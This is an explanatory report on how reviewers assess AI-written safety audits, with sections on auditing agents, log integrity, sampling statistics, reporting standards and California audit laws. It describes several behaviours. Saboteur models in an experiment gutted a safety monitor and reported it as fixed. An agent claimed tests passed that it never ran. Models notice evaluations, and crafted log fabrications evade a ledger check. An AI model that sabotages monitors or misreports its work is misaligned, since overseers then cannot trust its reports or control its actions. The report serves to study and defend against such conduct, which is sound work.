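# How reviewers judge the trustworthiness of AI-generated safety evaluation and audit reports

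## What an AI-generated safety report is and who judges it

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, usually before release, and report what they find. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which the tester acts as an adversary and tries to get the model to do harm, lie or evade its safeguards. An audit is a broader, systematic investigation of a model or the company behind it, meant to answer a question such as whether the model conceals some of its goals. Until recently, people did almost all of this work, but AI systems now run many of the tests, read the results and draft the findings.

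An AI-generated safety report is an account of a safety test, audit or investigation, drafted entirely or mostly by an AI system. The reviewer is whoever must decide whether to rely on the report, such as a colleague, an outside auditor, a client or a regulator. Reviewers rarely watched the tests and often cannot repeat them, so they judge from the document and any record of the work that comes with it.

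### How AI systems came to run audits

In July 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described three auditing agents, which are AI systems that test another model, the target, and report their findings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for building them. Human researchers could not keep pace with the number of models and the range of behaviours to examine, and nobody could tell how much an audit had missed. Researchers had tried to measure this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it. A person can play each game only once, because they then know the answer, whereas an AI agent can start afresh as often as the researchers like.

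The investigator agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. The researchers tested it on a game that human teams had already played, in which players look for a goal that a model has learned to keep secret. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42%. The evaluation agent designed, coded, ran and analysed a test for a given behaviour, such as flattering the user. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The red-teaming agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious-looking conversations that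 a human then had to read.

These figures measure detection, not how accurately the agents wrote up what they found or whether a reader would have believed it. Marks and colleagues also warn that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones, and that they developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it.

Such systems have since become routine, at least at Anthropic. In October 2025 the company released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that it has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic passed development of the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would regard its results as neutral. The scale of assessments has also grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report published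 alongside the model, includes an alignment assessment for which the company generated tens of thousands of transcripts, but experts read only hundreds. The company also used automated summaries to inspect more than a million transcripts from training. Outside investigators also relied on AI analysts when they examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### One report from start to finish

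Readers can follow a single audit and see where it went wrong in an experiment at Anthropic, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. They added two benign versions, ran a lightweight form of the usual pre-release audit on all five, and asked a human auditor to identify the saboteurs.

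The audit began with about 700 seed instructions, each a short description of a scenario in ordinary language. The auditing agent turned each one into a conversation with the target, playing the user and making up the documents and tool results the target received. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the agent poses as a hospital administrator and lets the target find a memo in which management says it will shut down any system that prefers expensive treatments. The example tests whether the target then disables the monitoring.

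An AI-run audit can go wrong in many ways that don't show in the final report. Early versions of Petri's auditing agent asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios or gave up after one refusal. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the agent sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, and so tested obedience instead. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing agents with real cases of misuse, describes existing auditors that refuse to play a malicious user or fail to elicit harmful behavior, which makes the target look safer than it is.

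The target model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being under evaluation, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. A sentence such as "the model showed no sign of sabotage" could be true because the model was harmless, because the scenario was weak or because the model had noticed the test.

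The saboteur audit produced about 2,100 transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a run, with the agent's messages, reasoning and actions. A log is only the list of the agent's actions, which the surrounding software records and the agent does not write. The self-report is the agent's closing account of what it did. In one transcript, a saboteur received an urgent request to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The saboteur edited two functions to return empty lists, which left the monitor with nothing to look for. In its self-report, the saboteur said that the service was fixed and that it had "simplified the risk detector". Someone who read only the self-report would have seen a competent repair, but the sabotage was visible in the edits.

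The transcripts also included the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions. Another saboteur refused an employee's unauthorised demand to deploy a model. Its visible conduct was exemplary, but it had written in its chain of thought that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that refusing might earn it more autonomy later. Reviewers cannot count on a chain of thought to reveal this much. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted some of the key information it had used from its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their training method may have made the saboteurs' confessions unusually easy to obtain. The process record is the logs, transcripts, chains of thought and any other material that a reviewer receives as evidence of how the work was done.

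People can't read 2,100 transcripts quickly, so the next step is an AI judge, a language model that scores or classifies another system's output or transcript. Petri's judge rates each conversation on 36 default dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. These scores have problems that a table of averages with error bars doesn't show. Anthropic found that its judges tended to invent details of what they had read, and reduced this by having the judge extract quotations first and base its summary on them. Judges also occasionally marked a conversation as misaligned in violation of explicit scoring rules. A trial in which five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge found slight evidence that some judges favoured their own model family. The scores also mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose.

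The audit nearly failed when the auditing agent drafted its summary report. For the saboteur with the crudest training, the report gave clear examples and the scores stood out. For the other two, it raised no flag and their average scores looked like those of the benign models, so every sentence of such a report could be true and it would still clear both saboteurs. The summaries of single transcripts had almost always identified the sabotage, but the agent left it out when it condensed thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder and more erratic misbehaviour.

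A human reviewer, Sam Bowman, rescued the audit by going back to the transcripts. Bowman has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. Given two hours, he opened the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, found sabotage by all three saboteurs, and identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models. This is about the closest published evidence to the situation of someone reviewing an AI-generated safety report, but it covers only one expert, five models and one company. It shows that a summary can lose decisive evidence, but not how often that happens. Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the better-behaved public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that saboteurs whose bad work looked like honest mistakes would be much harder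 to catch.

### Who the reviewers are

Laboratory staff have the best access because they can open the transcripts, rerun a test and ask the colleague who designed it. They decide whether to release the model, hold it back or send it for more work, and several people may share that decision. According to Mowshowitz, one team at Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 for specific capabilities, a second team criticised the findings, an officer responsible for the company's scaling policy received them, and the chief executive decided. The people at the end of such a chain are probably judging a report based on earlier reports.

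Outside evaluators are mostly small nonprofits and consultancies, and they have little time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model but got four, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. They must decide what they are willing to publish under their own name, and they depend on the companies for access. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that this dependence gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

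Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Anthropic has proposed seating outside evaluators among its staff and giving them a right to publish. Chiodo objects that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the people they audit will find it hard to criticise them.

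Clients, the organisations that buy a model or commission a test, decide whether to use the system and under what restrictions. They commonly see only the finished document, and system cards often give them little detail on how the developer reached its results, according to NPR. Regulators decide whether a developer's account is good enough or an inquiry is needed. When NPR wrote, however, no law yet required developers to admit third-party evaluators.

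Reviewers also get help from AI systems. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortfalls. The draft did not mention signs that when Opus 5 directs other agents, it can pass their claims on to users without verifying them, and it understated how often the model made confident claims that it later retracted. Anthropic revised the text. The comparison caught real omissions, but this method can only find problems that someone at the company has already noticed.

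### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a reviewer's confidence in a report or decision to rely on it. A report is trustworthy if its claims match what happened in the tests and it omits nothing that would change the reviewer's decision. A reviewer can therefore fail by believing too much or too little. In the saboteur experiment, a reviewer who accepted the agent's summary would have passed two dangerous models. One who rejected everything the agent produced would have lost a correct warning about the third model, along with the scores that led Bowman to the incriminating transcripts. In ordinary cases, too much doubt can also delay a sound model or use up the few days an evaluator has on checking claims that were right.

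The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a source as much as its reliability warrants. This is hard when the reviewer has mainly surface cues, which are features visible without checking the evidence, such as fluent prose, length, citations, a confident tone, and a label naming the author. A language model can easily produce most of these regardless of the quality of the work. The usual remedy is a spot check, in which the reviewer verifies a sample of the claims or records against the evidence. Bowman spent his two hours on a kind of spot check, which worked partly because he could use the scores to decide where to look.

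Trust is also far easier to measure than trustworthiness. Researchers can ask reviewers how confident they are or watch what they accept, but to know whether that confidence was deserved, they need an independent source for the right answer, such as flaws they planted themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models do not disclose when asked, and used them to compare tools an auditing agent might use. No study seems to have yet given such agents' reports to a large group of reviewers and counted how often they believed the right ones. Most evidence about reviewers' judgement comes from studies of related material, such as code, security findings and research summaries.

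## What a report and its process record can and cannot prove

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed studies of autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems, and grouped what people must know to rely on a machine sensibly into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably it has done it before. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. In trust between people, purpose also includes whether the other person has a motive to lie.

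A reviewer of a safety report needs to know how often the auditing agent's earlier findings held up, which scenarios it ran, how it scored them, and whose interests it serves. The reviewer can't always answer the last question by looking at the developer's interests, because a company could unknowingly assign an audit to a model like the saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment. Lee and See argued that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, but this no longer holds in every case.

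Trust can match reliability on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See require resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution means that trust differs clearly between better and worse systems. A reviewer who is 70% confident in every report has no resolution, even if 70% of the reports are right. Specificity means that trust applies to a particular function. In the saboteur audit, a reviewer with specific trust would have relied on the agent's accurate summaries of individual transcripts and doubted its overall report.

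The operators in these studies mostly got their information from displays that engineers had designed, whereas an AI system that reports on its own work writes the information its reviewers see. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that a coding agent's plan and closing summary come from the same process whose behaviour they describe, and they found that the summaries leave out most of what the agent did. In one session, an agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. This can happen without dishonesty, because an agent that misunderstands its task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its report.

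An operator who trusts a faulty controller often sees it fail and trusts it less afterwards, but a reviewer who accepts a faulty safety report may not find out for months, if ever.

### Who controls the record

A reviewer can't check a report against itself, so it matters who could have written or altered each record behind it. In financial auditing, under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. An earlier version of the standard also rates evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly. Reviewers can use the same principle to rank the evidence from AI-run audits, from weakest to strongest.

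| Record | Who controls it | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, plan or chain of thought | The agent | Almost nothing | Whether the work happened at all |
| Log kept by the surrounding software | Whoever runs that software | False descriptions of logged actions, if the agent cannot edit the log | Actions that the software left out or invented |
| Record stored beyond the reach of the agent and its software | An independent party | Omissions and inventions, as far as the outside recorder can observe | Actions that bypassed the recorder |
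| Result that the reviewer reproduces | The reviewer | An invented result, or one that came from a single lucky run | What happened in the original run, and whether the test measures anything useful |

Text written by the agent is weak evidence, but it can commit the agent to a claim that others can check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy at issue, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "In the 700 scenarios run in March, the model never disabled a monitor, according to logs held by the cloud provider" comes much closer to meeting this standard than "the model is safe", which specifies none of these things.

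A log is better evidence if the agent can't edit it, but often it can. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep their logs in a simple file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite.

The harness (the software that runs the agent, calls its tools and records its actions) can also leave actions out of the record without anyone interfering. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls went missing in this or a similar way in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Every remaining entry was true, and a reader could not tell that anything was missing. In a safety audit, the missing reply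 could be the one in which the model tried something forbidden.

Developers can protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of text, and it changes if the text changes. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so editing an entry later breaks its link to the next. The chain doesn't ensure that the entries were true when they were written. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and then made it falsify its record as it ran, by leaving out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

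A hash chain also fails against someone who controls the whole file, who can change an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. The last entry is even easier to change because no later entry carries its fingerprint, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains. In the system that paper describes, the last entry holds the verdict on the whole run. The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to a witness. A copy in the operator's own terminal is a weak witness, a build log that nobody can edit is better, and a signature from a service that the run cannot reach is better still. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) requires an outside witness for AI systems that carry out authorised break-ins to find security flaws, which is similar to red-teaming.

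### What an outside record adds

A witness to the fingerprints can show that nobody rewrote the log, but not that the log was complete. Zhao proves this by imagining two worlds. In one, an agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both worlds, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish them. A reviewer can tell them apart if a mail gateway run by another team has recorded the third email.

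Refuting a claim such as "a person approves every email" takes much less evidence than supporting it. To refute it, a reviewer needs one authentic record of an email and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. To support it, the reviewer needs independent records that would have revealed any violation. Safety reports often claim that something did not happen, such as an attempt at sabotage by the model, and these claims are hard to support for the same reason. When the records are not enough to decide, Zhao recommends that auditors call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. The proof assumes that the outside recorder is accurate and that the audited party cannot influence it. Zhao made up the email case for teaching and has not tested the method on real audits.

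Dai and colleagues built and tested an outside record, which they call a ledger. They placed it at the two points a harness cannot avoid, where it exchanges messages with the model and where it starts programs or changes files. They compared the ledger with the harness's own record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or alteration. With rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

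In a harder experiment, the harness told the model that a failed test had passed and wrote the same lie in its record. The lie then entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. But the ledger had also recorded the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, which exposed the lie in all 11 runs where it occurred. A harness could still falsify the details of a run's final output, because an exit code gives little information about what a program printed.

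Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it too. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the ledger. Reviewers should get such copies directly from the provider where they can. Similarly, under PCAOB (2025) guidance, financial auditors who receive outside information through the audited company should evaluate whether it is reliable, which includes understanding where the company got it.

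These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and each altered record in the main tests contained a single change. The detection rates may not hold for an audit with thousands of long conversations. The reason the ledger worked probably applies to such an audit too, since auditing agents also have to call a model and act through software.

Even a complete and authentic record doesn't show whether the test was any good. If the auditing agent wrote 700 weak scenarios, the record proves only that it ran them. Reproducing the result doesn't solve this either, as Zhao shows with a benchmark for tools that detect when an agent has more access than its task needs. A rerun matched the published output character for character. But on one of the benchmark's six data sources, a rule that used only the order of the entries in each file got a perfect score. That score is reproducible,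 but it reflects how the researchers assembled the data. To learn whether a safety test measures what it should, a reviewer has to examine the scenarios and the scoring, and preferably try some scenarios of their own.

### How far a record should change a reviewer's mind

Lee and See found many studies in which trust depended on features with no obvious link to what a system could do. In one, readers trusted a research article more when it came with a formal photograph of the author, and less when the photograph was informal. The photograph should have made little difference, because posing for a formal one is just as easy for someone who has written a bad article.

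Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. It gives the probability that an audit was properly done, once the reviewer has seen a full process record:

P(proper | record) = P(record | proper) × P(proper) ÷ [P(record | proper) × P(proper) + P(record | poor) × P(poor)]

In an invented example, a reviewer thinks there is a 0.70 chance that an audit was properly done, and knows that 95% of proper audits come with a full record. Of 1,000 such audits, 700 are proper, and 665 of those have a full record. If 80% of poor audits also have one, that adds 240 of the 300 poor audits. After seeing a full record, the reviewer's confidence should then be 665 ÷ 905, or about 0.73, hardly more than before. If only 5% of poor audits can produce such a record, the figure is 665 ÷ 680, or about 0.98.

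The two cases differ only in how easily a poor audit can produce the same record as a proper one. A proper audit is 1.2 times as likely as a poor one to have the record in the first case and 19 times as likely in the second. If there is no full record, confidence that the audit was proper should fall to about 0.37 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

Several weak cues count separately only if they are independent. Three independent cues, each as weak as the easily faked record, would raise confidence from 0.70 to about 0.80. But a language model can produce fluent prose, a long methods section and a neat list of citations in one go. If these always appear together, they count as one cue, and the reviewer's confidence should rise only to 0.73. A cue can also lose its value over time, because developers who learn that reviewers look for it have a reason to supply it whether or not the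 work was good.

Reviewers rarely know these rates, but the *Hearsay* experiments measured some of them for the narrower question of whether a record is genuine. Dai and colleagues had twenty people read original and altered records, with three people reading each one. By majority vote, they passed 90% of the originals and 63% of the altered copies. A reviewer who starts out 70% sure that a record is genuine should therefore be only about 77% sure after such a panel passes it. A pass from one of the AI models would raise this to about 90%, but that model also wrongly called 42% of the genuine records altered. A pass from the comparison with the ledger would raise it to about 99%, assuming the rates from the test with fixed rules.

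Those rates come from scripted alterations that weren't designed to evade the ledger. When Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would go undetected, it succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. They fixed this weakness with a one-line change, and the model then failed in all 50 new attempts.

### What a spot check can show

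Suppose a share p of the transcripts contains an error and the reviewer picks n at random. The chance of seeing no error is about (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean sample, the reviewer finds the highest plausible error rate by solving for the p at which this chance falls to 5%.

If a reviewer checks 30 transcripts and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of transcripts checked gives a close approximation, in this case 10%. If one of the 30 contains an error, the limit rises to about 15%.

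A reviewer who reads only a sample of transcripts can easily miss a rare fault. If 2% of transcripts have the fault, a sample of 30 has about a 55% chance of including no faulty ones (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). At that rate, the saboteur audit's roughly 2,100 transcripts would include about 42 faulty ones, and the reviewer could miss them all. The reviewer would need to read about 150 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one with the fault.

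A reviewer would have to read about 300 transcripts without finding an error to show that the error rate is below 1%. Sam Bowman had two hours for his review, which would have left 24 seconds for each transcript. A sample of 300 would also miss a fault that appeared in only two of the 2,100 transcripts about 73% of the time. Missing the fault may not matter if it is a small scoring error, but it does if the two transcripts show a model disabling its monitor.

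This arithmetic assumes that the checker recognises every error they see. Readers in the *Hearsay* experiment noticed only 37% of the altered records. With a checker that weak, 30 apparently clean transcripts would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%, and the chance of missing a fault present in 2% of transcripts would rise from 55% to 80%. Sabotage may be easier or harder to notice than an altered record, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that the checker will notice every case.

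The transcripts must also be genuine, and the reviewer must be able to sample from all of them. If a developer supplies 2,000 transcripts and withholds 100, a random sample of the 2,000 reveals nothing about the missing 100. An outside count of the runs, such as the model provider's, would show that some were missing. A clean sample limits the error rate only among the transcripts supplied, and doesn't show how the model will behave in situations the audit never tested.

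A reviewer who starts from sentences in the report and looks for the evidence behind them can find false claims, but will not find what the report left out. The agent's overall report in the saboteur audit could have passed this kind of check. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from randomly chosen transcripts and check whether the report reflects what is in them.

All of this fails if the AI agent picks the sample. Even if half of the 2,100 transcripts were faulty, 1,050 clean ones would remain, and the agent could hand over any 30 of them. Thirty clean transcripts would then be about as likely after a terrible audit as after a good one, so by Bayes' rule they should not change the reviewer's mind. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent asked for representative examples may choose clear and tidy ones. It is safer for the developer to first give the reviewer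 the fingerprints of all the transcripts. The reviewer then draws random numbers and asks for the matching transcripts. The developer can't swap a transcript at that point without changing its fingerprint.

Bowman selected conversations by the AI judge's scores rather than at random. The sabotage he found was still evidence, but if he had found none, he could not have put any limit on the error rate, because the judge might have given the worst conversations low scores. A reviewer with two hours could spend most of that time on the high-scoring conversations and the rest on a random sample of the others, which would also test how well the judge's scores identified the worst conversations.

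## What practitioners, standards and laws ask of a report

A reviewer can draw a random sample of transcripts or compare a log with an outside record only if the report describes the tests well enough for the reviewer to find those materials. Red-teamers, researchers, a Canadian government department and lawmakers have set out what that description should contain. Most seem to have assumed that a human would write the report.

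### What red-teamers want to read

*Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, which Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports on interviews with 17 people who red-team AI systems. The interviewees agreed that a report should give the threat model (who might cause harm, how, and to what), the details of the method, the harms the testers elicited, and information that helps someone fix the problem.

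A reader can't tell which risks a clean result covers unless the report states the threat model. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a tool that plants malicious instructions to trick an office assistant into emailing confidential information. Testing with that tool reveals little about whether the same assistant might destroy a company's systems while working for an ordinary user. An auditing agent could make this gap harder to notice, because it can produce thousands of conversations under a single threat model, and a reader may mistake the large number for broad coverage.

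The description of the method should include the instructions given to testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) draws on earlier exercises and controlled simulations, in which changing the type of risk named in the instructions affected the harms elicited about as much as changing the target model. A short list of harms may therefore reflect narrow instructions as much as a safe model. The paper recommends that testers who can't publish their instructions describe them along a fixed set of dimensions, so that readers can compare exercises.

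In an AI-run audit, the equivalent is the list of seed instructions, such as the 700 or so in the saboteur audit. This list is probably one of the least demanding things a reviewer can ask for. A reviewer could read a good part of it in the time it takes to read a handful of transcripts, and would see at once if whole categories of behaviour were missing.

The list of harms and the advice on fixing them also make a report easier to check. An engineer who reads "The model changed two functions in the safety monitor so that they return empty lists" knows which file to open and would soon notice if the claim were false. A vaguer statement, such as "The model occasionally made unreliable edits", would give the engineer nothing to look for.

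Red-teamers have lacked a common report format for some time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers and found that exercises often had a vague purpose and differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. Two years later, Ji and Shea-Blymyer still describe reporting as inconsistent, partly because the work is qualitative and depends heavily on context. But they interviewed testers, and a report that helps another tester may not help an executive or a regulator.

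### What published reports leave out

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, measured how much of this information reports include. They scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They used the audit card, a nine-item form they designed after reviewing 25 papers on AI evaluation. Three items apply throughout the report and cover the justification for its choices, its assumptions and its limitations. The other six cover who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and how others could review or correct the work.

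A report received 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The reports scored fairly well on limitations (an average of 1.30), scope (1.25) and procedures (1.15). They scored badly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only 3 of the 20 gave any details of how people were chosen, what conflicts of interest they had or what their contracts said, and those details were mostly about people hired as a human comparison group for the tests rather than about the auditors.

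No report stated when its findings would expire, such as after further training or a change to the software around the model. A developer may keep changing a model after the evaluators finish, so a report that is accurate about the version they tested can still mislead someone deciding about the version being sold.

Some items with higher average scores still had gaps. The reports averaged 1.10 for review and communication, but that item also covers summaries, definitions and contact details, and only six reports described any form of review. The need to state assumptions was a central argument in 23 of the 25 papers, yet only 12 of the 20 reports stated any. The developer also didn't reliably predict a report's score, since the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

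All 20 reports came out before Anthropic described its auditing agents in July 2025, so people presumably wrote most of them. They are the baseline for AI-generated reports. An AI-generated report that leaves out who paid for the audit or how long the testers had shares that fault with most of the 20, so a reviewer can't conclude from the omission that the underlying work was unusually poor.

A complete card is also weak evidence. Staufer and colleagues scored only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and justifying this. A language model could fill in all nine items fluently for a badly run audit. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that such disclosures are difficult to verify. An evaluator can confirm some entries, such as the dates of its contract and the version of the model it received, but the agent's reasons for choosing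 its scenarios may exist only in text that the agent wrote.

### Reporting how an AI system did the scoring

The most specific advice on automated scoring is in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED). It is part of a series by an international network of government AI testing bodies. Its minimum list, which resembles the audit card, covers the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. If an AI judge did the scoring, the evaluator should also give the judge's prompt and model version and say how far people checked its scores.

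The guidance also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is about 74% to 89%. A rival model that scored 87% might therefore be no better.

The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for a judge that repeats the same mistake. If the judge had wrongly passed 10 of the 83 answers, the correct score would be 73%, just outside the published range. A larger test would narrow the range without correcting the error. ISED therefore advises evaluators to have people spot-check the judge's decisions and to report how many they checked.

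Evaluators can't publish everything, however. Questions about making weapons could help someone make them, a detailed account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards could help others repeat it, and future models may train on published test questions, which makes the test useless. ISED suggests different versions of a report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need the full findings to fix the model. If evaluators withhold a dataset, they should describe how they made and validated it, perhaps with invented examples.

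This is sensible, but it gives the public the least evidence and makes it hard to tell whether something was left out from prudence or self-interest. An evaluator could ease the problem by publishing fingerprints of the withheld transcripts and letting a trusted body inspect a random sample.

ISED's guidance doesn't cover AI systems that draft the report. An evaluator could follow all of it, including the advice on AI judges, without mentioning that another model had condensed the scores and transcripts into the final text. In the saboteur audit, the evidence of sabotage was lost at that step.

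### What the laws require

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors and their reports. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The auditor's report must include:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with any documentation needed to show what they rest on
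- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covered them
- the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

The auditor must keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years. It may not have interests that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, or evaluate its own work for the company. People assigned to an audit may not look for a job with the company during the audit, and may not have held a job there in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards if the report covers the required subjects.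 The state can remove a registered auditor who breaks the law and refer the case to the attorney general.

The requirement to list what the auditor didn't assess is particularly useful because it helps readers catch omissions. If a report claims to cover sabotage but the auditor tested only one kind, the auditor has to say so.

AB 1405 doesn't mention AI-written findings, but some of its rules would affect them. It defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a firm that used an auditing agent would still have to sign the report and answer for it. The firm must exercise independent professional judgement in "preparing and reporting its findings and conclusions", and it might struggle to claim it had done so if it signed an agent's draft unread. It is unclear how much checking would be enough. The law doesn't specify who must record the supporting documentation, so a log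 that the agent could edit might qualify.

Another open question is whether an outside firm may use a developer's own model to audit that developer. The ban on evaluating one's own work applies to work the audit firm did, and the model is the developer's work. A regulator might still treat the firm's dependence on the model as a relationship that impairs its independence. The question has some practical importance because there is slight evidence that some AI judges favour their own model family.

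The second law, SB 813, requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show their competence and describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Grounds for suspending a verifier include material misrepresentations in its audit reports and inadequate documentation.

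SB 813 contains no rule on AI-written findings either. An applicant that planned to use auditing agents would presumably have to list them among its technologies. Verifiers must also report changes to their application information every year, so the state might learn of agents they adopted later. But a client reading an audit report would not necessarily learn how much of it an agent had written.

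Neither law covers every safety test. Both define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a large developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish, but it may exclude a red-team test that a company commissions for its own purposes. An earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the signed version does not. SB 813's framework takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, so no developer has to hire a verifier.

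The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, standards and company policies for reporting requirements or recommendations. Of the six national or regional regimes among them, only the EU's covered all nine items of the audit card, counting the March 2025 draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Of the 21 documents, eight covered the integrity of the process and only two covered the auditors' access and resources. The nine items don't include authorship by an AI system, so the EU's full score doesn't show how its rules treat AI-written findings.

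| Information for the reader | Staufer and colleagues | ISED | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits of the findings | Yes | Yes, with confidence intervals | Yes, with gaps in evidence and access |
| Auditor's ties to the developer | Yes, including selection and payment | Yes | Only a signed statement that the audit met the law's rules |
| When the findings expire | Yes | No | No |
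| How people checked an AI judge | No separate item | Yes | No |
| Whether an AI system drafted the report | No separate item | No | No |

### Whether a paid auditor can be strict

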